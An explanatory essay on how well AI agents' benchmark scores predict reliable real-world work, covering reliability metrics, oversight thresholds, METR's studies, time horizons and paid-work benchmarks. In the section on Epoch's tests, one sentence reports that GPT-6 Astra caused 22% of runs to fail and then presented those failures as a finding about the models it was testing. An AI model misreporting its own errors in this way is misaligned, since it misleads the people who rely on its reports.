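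The top-ranked agent kept all of its accuracy when tools failed but only 84% of it when the researchers reworded the instructions. Agents' confidence only weakly predicted whether they completed a task. The tracker measures the chance that an agent was more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate agent scored 0.54. Safety has improved in recent models, although incorrect charges and refunds remain the most common violation.

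Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly during two years of rapid gains in accuracy. They found that it improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on whether we compare absolute gains or proportional reductions in the shortfall. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 60.3% accuracy and 0.81 reliability, and its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% and 0.89. Accuracy rose much more in absolute terms, but the proportional reductions were similar, with the failure rate falling by about half and the shortfall in reliability by about two-fifths. A higher reasoning setting may also explain part of both gains. The GAIA results are therefore better evidence of a lag than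 the τ-bench results.

The study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety. The newest models in the tracker are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so its figures don't cover late-2026 models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

### Setting a target and paying for oversight

A company doesn't need an agent that is reliable by itself if people can catch enough of its mistakes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a paper from Scale AI, show how to find the cheapest oversight that meets a chosen target. The agent does each case and states its confidence. The company accepts the result if the confidence is above some threshold and sends it to a reviewer otherwise. If it accepts a share *c* of cases, of which a fraction *a* are right, and reviewers get a fraction *h* of the rest right, the reliability of the whole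 system is

*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*.

Suppose a company needs 90% of cases to be right, its reviewers get 95% right, and it is considering two agents that each get 80% right alone. The first agent is more accurate when it is more confident, and it gets 88% right among the 70% of cases where it is most confident. If the company accepts those cases and reviews the other 30%, 90.1% of all cases are right. The second agent's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, so 80% of the accepted cases are right at any confidence threshold, and the company has to review about 67% of cases to reach its target. At $4 a review, oversight costs $1.20 per case for the first agent and $2.68 for the second.

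Chatrath and colleagues found a similar difference in practice when they ran 16 systems on 750 clinical audits, in which an agent searches a patient's record to answer questions such as whether a kidney injury followed a CT scan. GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. When the models' confidence was used to choose cases for human review, reaching a target of 76% required reviewing 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 29.6% for Sonnet 5. Choosing cases at random would have meant reviewing roughly 48% for either system, given the five-point safety margin the researchers used, so using confidence saved about twice as much review work with Sonnet 5 as with GPT-5.4.

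The threshold has to pass a test on new cases. The researchers chose it using half of the audits, then tested it unchanged on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of its confidence interval was above the target, which guards against a lucky result. A company that changes the agent has to run the cases again.

The weakest part of the study is that Chatrath and colleagues assumed reviewers would get 90% of cases right instead of measuring their accuracy. Under that assumption, no threshold could raise the whole system's accuracy above 90%. A hospital that needed 95% would have to find better reviewers or a much better agent. Reviewers may also do worse than usual on the cases they receive, because those are likely to be the hard ones. A company can measure reviewers' accuracy on such cases before deployment by having its own staff review a sample.

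### Will higher accuracy be enough?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would be reliable by any definition, which would make these measurements unnecessary, but they say current agents are far from that. In AI as Normal Technology, they estimate that agents would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable errors stopped mattering in high-stakes unattended work. They acknowledge that reliability would reach 100% in about three years if it kept rising at a constant rate, but they don't expect this because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

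The objection is right that high enough accuracy makes an agent consistent. For a given average, pass^8 is lowest when the agent is equally likely to fail every task, as Agent A is. An agent that averages 90% could therefore have a pass^8 anywhere from 43% to 90%, so a buyer would have to measure it. But at an average of 99.9%, pass^8 can't be lower than 99.2%.

High accuracy doesn't limit the damage from the remaining failures. An agent that handles 100,000 requests a month at 99.9% accuracy will fail about 100 of them. A company could tolerate 100 badly formatted replies, but not 100 deleted customer accounts. The amount of supervision matters too. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite making many mistakes, because programmers review what they write.

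Accuracy this high is also hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a tester would need about 3,000 separate cases without a failure. Repeated runs of the same case don't count toward that total, and the cleaned-up τ-bench airline test has 26 cases.

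## Comparing benchmark scores with real work

A programmer would normally review an agent's code before a company accepted it, but SWE-bench grades code only by running tests. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study that added this review.

METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They judged 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. METR included the other 31 to see whether the tests had rejected good work, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only 1 of the 27 problems involved. (OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests much more often, but it looked at problems chosen for being hard.)

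The maintainers also reviewed a sample of the original human fixes. They accepted only 68%, although the projects had merged all of them years before. METR treated this as a measure of how inconsistent reviewers are and divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The adjustment narrowed the gap between test scores and acceptance rates from about 35 points to about 24. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of problems and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, before the adjustment.

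Some of the rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The difference would matter to a company because a reviewer can tidy up clumsy code but may not notice when a patch passes the tests without fixing the bug.

The human fixes in METR's study had gone through review and revision, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback, so METR does not conclude that agents are unable to write acceptable code. It expects that better prompting would solve many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed. METR also says that benchmarks remain useful for comparing models, but it objects to assuming that a model with a 60% score would resolve 60% of real issues.

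### Whether agents save developers time

METR's best-known study, a randomized trial published in July 2025, measured how long developers took to complete tasks. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to speed them up, and Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that they still thought afterward that it had.

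That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time among the new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One said he or she avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task took. METR thinks AI was probably speeding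 developers up by early 2026, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much. The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem, since one participant described in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

An agent can have a respectable benchmark score and still slow people down. Suppose a task takes a developer time *T* by hand, instructing the agent and checking its work takes *c*, and the result is usable with probability *p*. If the developer redoes the failures by hand, the average time with the agent is

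*c* + (1 − *p*)*T*,

which is shorter than *T* only when *c* is less than *pT*. For an hour-long task and an agent that succeeds half the time, 15 minutes of instructing and checking brings the average down to 45 minutes. With 40 minutes of it, the average rises to 70. SWE-bench estimates something like *p*, under its own definition of success. The trials measured the total time, for developers who knew their projects well and so had a low *T*.

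### What a time horizon measures

Forecasters often rely on another METR measure, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the length of the task. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to task length, which we can write as

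*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, known as its 50% time horizon. The horizon describes task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) updated these measurements and added much longer tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. But a manager who gave an agent jobs as long as its 50% horizon would get about half of them back wrong, even if the jobs resembled METR's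 tasks.

The tasks an agent completes fairly reliably can be much shorter than its 50% horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for work that its researchers delegated to agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If we place each group at the middle of its range (on a logarithmic scale) and draw METR's curve through the two points, the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. These estimates are rough because they rest on only two points.

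METR also publishes 80% horizons and says they have followed much the same trend as the 50% ones. But the 80% horizons depend heavily on the choice of curve. In a note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) says that reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the results.

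At a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Disputes over the METR chart

Critics object that METR's tasks are too tidy, and METR largely agrees. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR found in earlier work that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

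The November update therefore added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Sayash Kapoor of the Princeton group welcomed the new tasks and said much more of this work was needed.

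The human times are uncertain too. METR's testers are skilled but new to each task, like a freelancer or a recent hire, and METR says its times probably overstate how long someone familiar with the work would need. A company's own specialist might finish one of METR's eight-hour tasks in much less time. But METR also leaves failed attempts out of its averages, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between testers could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more certain than any single horizon.

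Estimates of long horizons are the least certain. METR's January 2026 suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or more (METR, 2026). When METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, said in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* not to take the number literally. The newer, longer tasks help, but Faisal notes that most of their human completion times are estimated rather than measured.

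Multiplying task time by the same factor may not always require the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends the chart in a straight line assumes that each tenfold increase is equally hard.

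In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such forecasts have already failed. According to Faisal's summary, Naam estimates that the time horizon at 80% success on real internal work is about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

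Naam's comparison is strong evidence against using the chart to predict how much research AI companies can hand over to AI. It is weaker evidence against METR's measurements, because the long horizons in the comparison are extrapolated rather than measured by METR. The companies' data may also include tasks that no one could have completed as described.

### Tests built from paid work

Other benchmarks are based on work that people are paid to do. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare an AI's work with a professional's. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects and tests whether a client would accept the result. Epoch AI turned its own staff's work into a test and scores the output against a rubric listing what it expects from an employee.

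These methods can give very different scores for the same work. If an agent met nine of the ten requirements on every project, it would score 90% on a rubric but 0% with a client who insisted on all ten. An expert comparing its work with a professional's might still prefer the agent's whenever the professional had missed two requirements. Work can therefore win a comparison like GDPval's without being ready to use, and may still be useful if it fails on the Remote Labor Index.

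In early Remote Labor Index results, from the time of GPT-5, the best agent completed only 2.5% of 240 projects in 23 fields to an acceptable standard, according to a reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). About 46% of the failures were below professional quality, and about 36% were incomplete or had unusable files. Those agents are now more than a year old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the reasons for failure show how strict the standard is, since a client can't use an animation that is only mostly finished.

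In a more recent test by Epoch, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Each had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would have, and one attempt without help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65% of the rubric. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, since Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

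Hong's November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met Epoch's standard for employees. The test is somewhat biased against the models, however, because it keeps only tasks that agents cannot yet do. When Fable 5.1 became able to make acceptable basic charts most of the time, Epoch dropped that task from the test and partly automated it.

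Benchmark rankings also depend on which occupations are tested. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so it would have been a poor choice for a software company. The result in a buyer's own field is therefore a better guide than the overall ranking.

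The OpenClaw Foundation released ShellBench in November 2026 to test agents on ordinary office work. It gives them short requests and a messy workspace of emails, spreadsheets, receipts and PDFs. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that the best models completed about 60% of its 100 tasks. Omitted information accounted for 51% of the failures, and in 87% of those cases the agent had found the information but left it out of its answer.

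GPT-6 Astra completed 62.5% of the tasks at $1.01 per run, and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 61.4% at 17 cents. Each completed task therefore cost about $1.62 with GPT-6 Astra and 28 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol. Rubio-Licht also reports that GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 75% to 49% when the test was repeated twice more. These figures look like its pass@3 (the share of tasks completed in at least one of three runs) and pass^3 (the share completed in all three), which would fit its average of 62.5%. OpenClaw makes one of the scaffolds that scored slightly above Anthropic's Claude Code, so it has a stake in that result.

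All of these tests score a finished piece of work. They leave out most of the rest of the job, such as asking a client what they meant, responding to criticism and dealing with a mistake discovered a month later. They also don't measure how long it takes someone to find the errors in work that is 65% right.

### What companies rely on

Many companies that run agents do not use benchmarks to decide whether the agents work. *Measuring Agents in Production*, a study from December 2025, found that 75% of the teams in its case studies had no benchmark set. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which some users get one version of a product and others get another.

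Testing an agent with real users on a company's own tasks avoids the problem of unrealistic tasks. But users have to put up with the agent's failures, which rules out this method for the first trial of an agent that can issue refunds or change medical records. Users also can't report errors they don't notice, and METR's first trial showed that even experts can misjudge whether a tool is saving them time.

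Agent projects can fail for reasons that neither benchmarks nor A/B tests would reveal. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. A company could cancel a project for any of these reasons even if the agent did every task correctly. The agent might also lack access to the data it needs, or automate something that was never expensive. Whether a project survives is therefore only weak evidence of how well its agent works.

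AI companies' own use of agents has grown quickly. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, an elevenfold increase. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. These researchers have free access and unusual expertise, so other companies shouldn't expect the same. Running time also measures activity rather than results, and some of the researchers complained of "AI slop".

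Still, OpenAI's researchers used agents heavily even though the agents, when left alone, failed more than half of the tasks that would take a person two hours or more. In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Unattended scores can greatly understate the value of agents that people steer, because a researcher can choose suitable tasks, correct an agent that goes off course, and quickly discard a bad result. OpenAI's rising success rates may partly reflect this skill, since its researchers changed what they delegated between March and October.

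The survey answers are opinions about a hypothetical trade, and developers in METR's first trial were wrong about a simpler question. The best test of a steered agent is to compare people working with and without it on the same kinds of tasks. METR found this hard with volunteers, who could leave the study or withhold their biggest jobs. An employer has more control because it can list the coming month's work, including large jobs, and then randomly choose which jobs staff will do with the agent.
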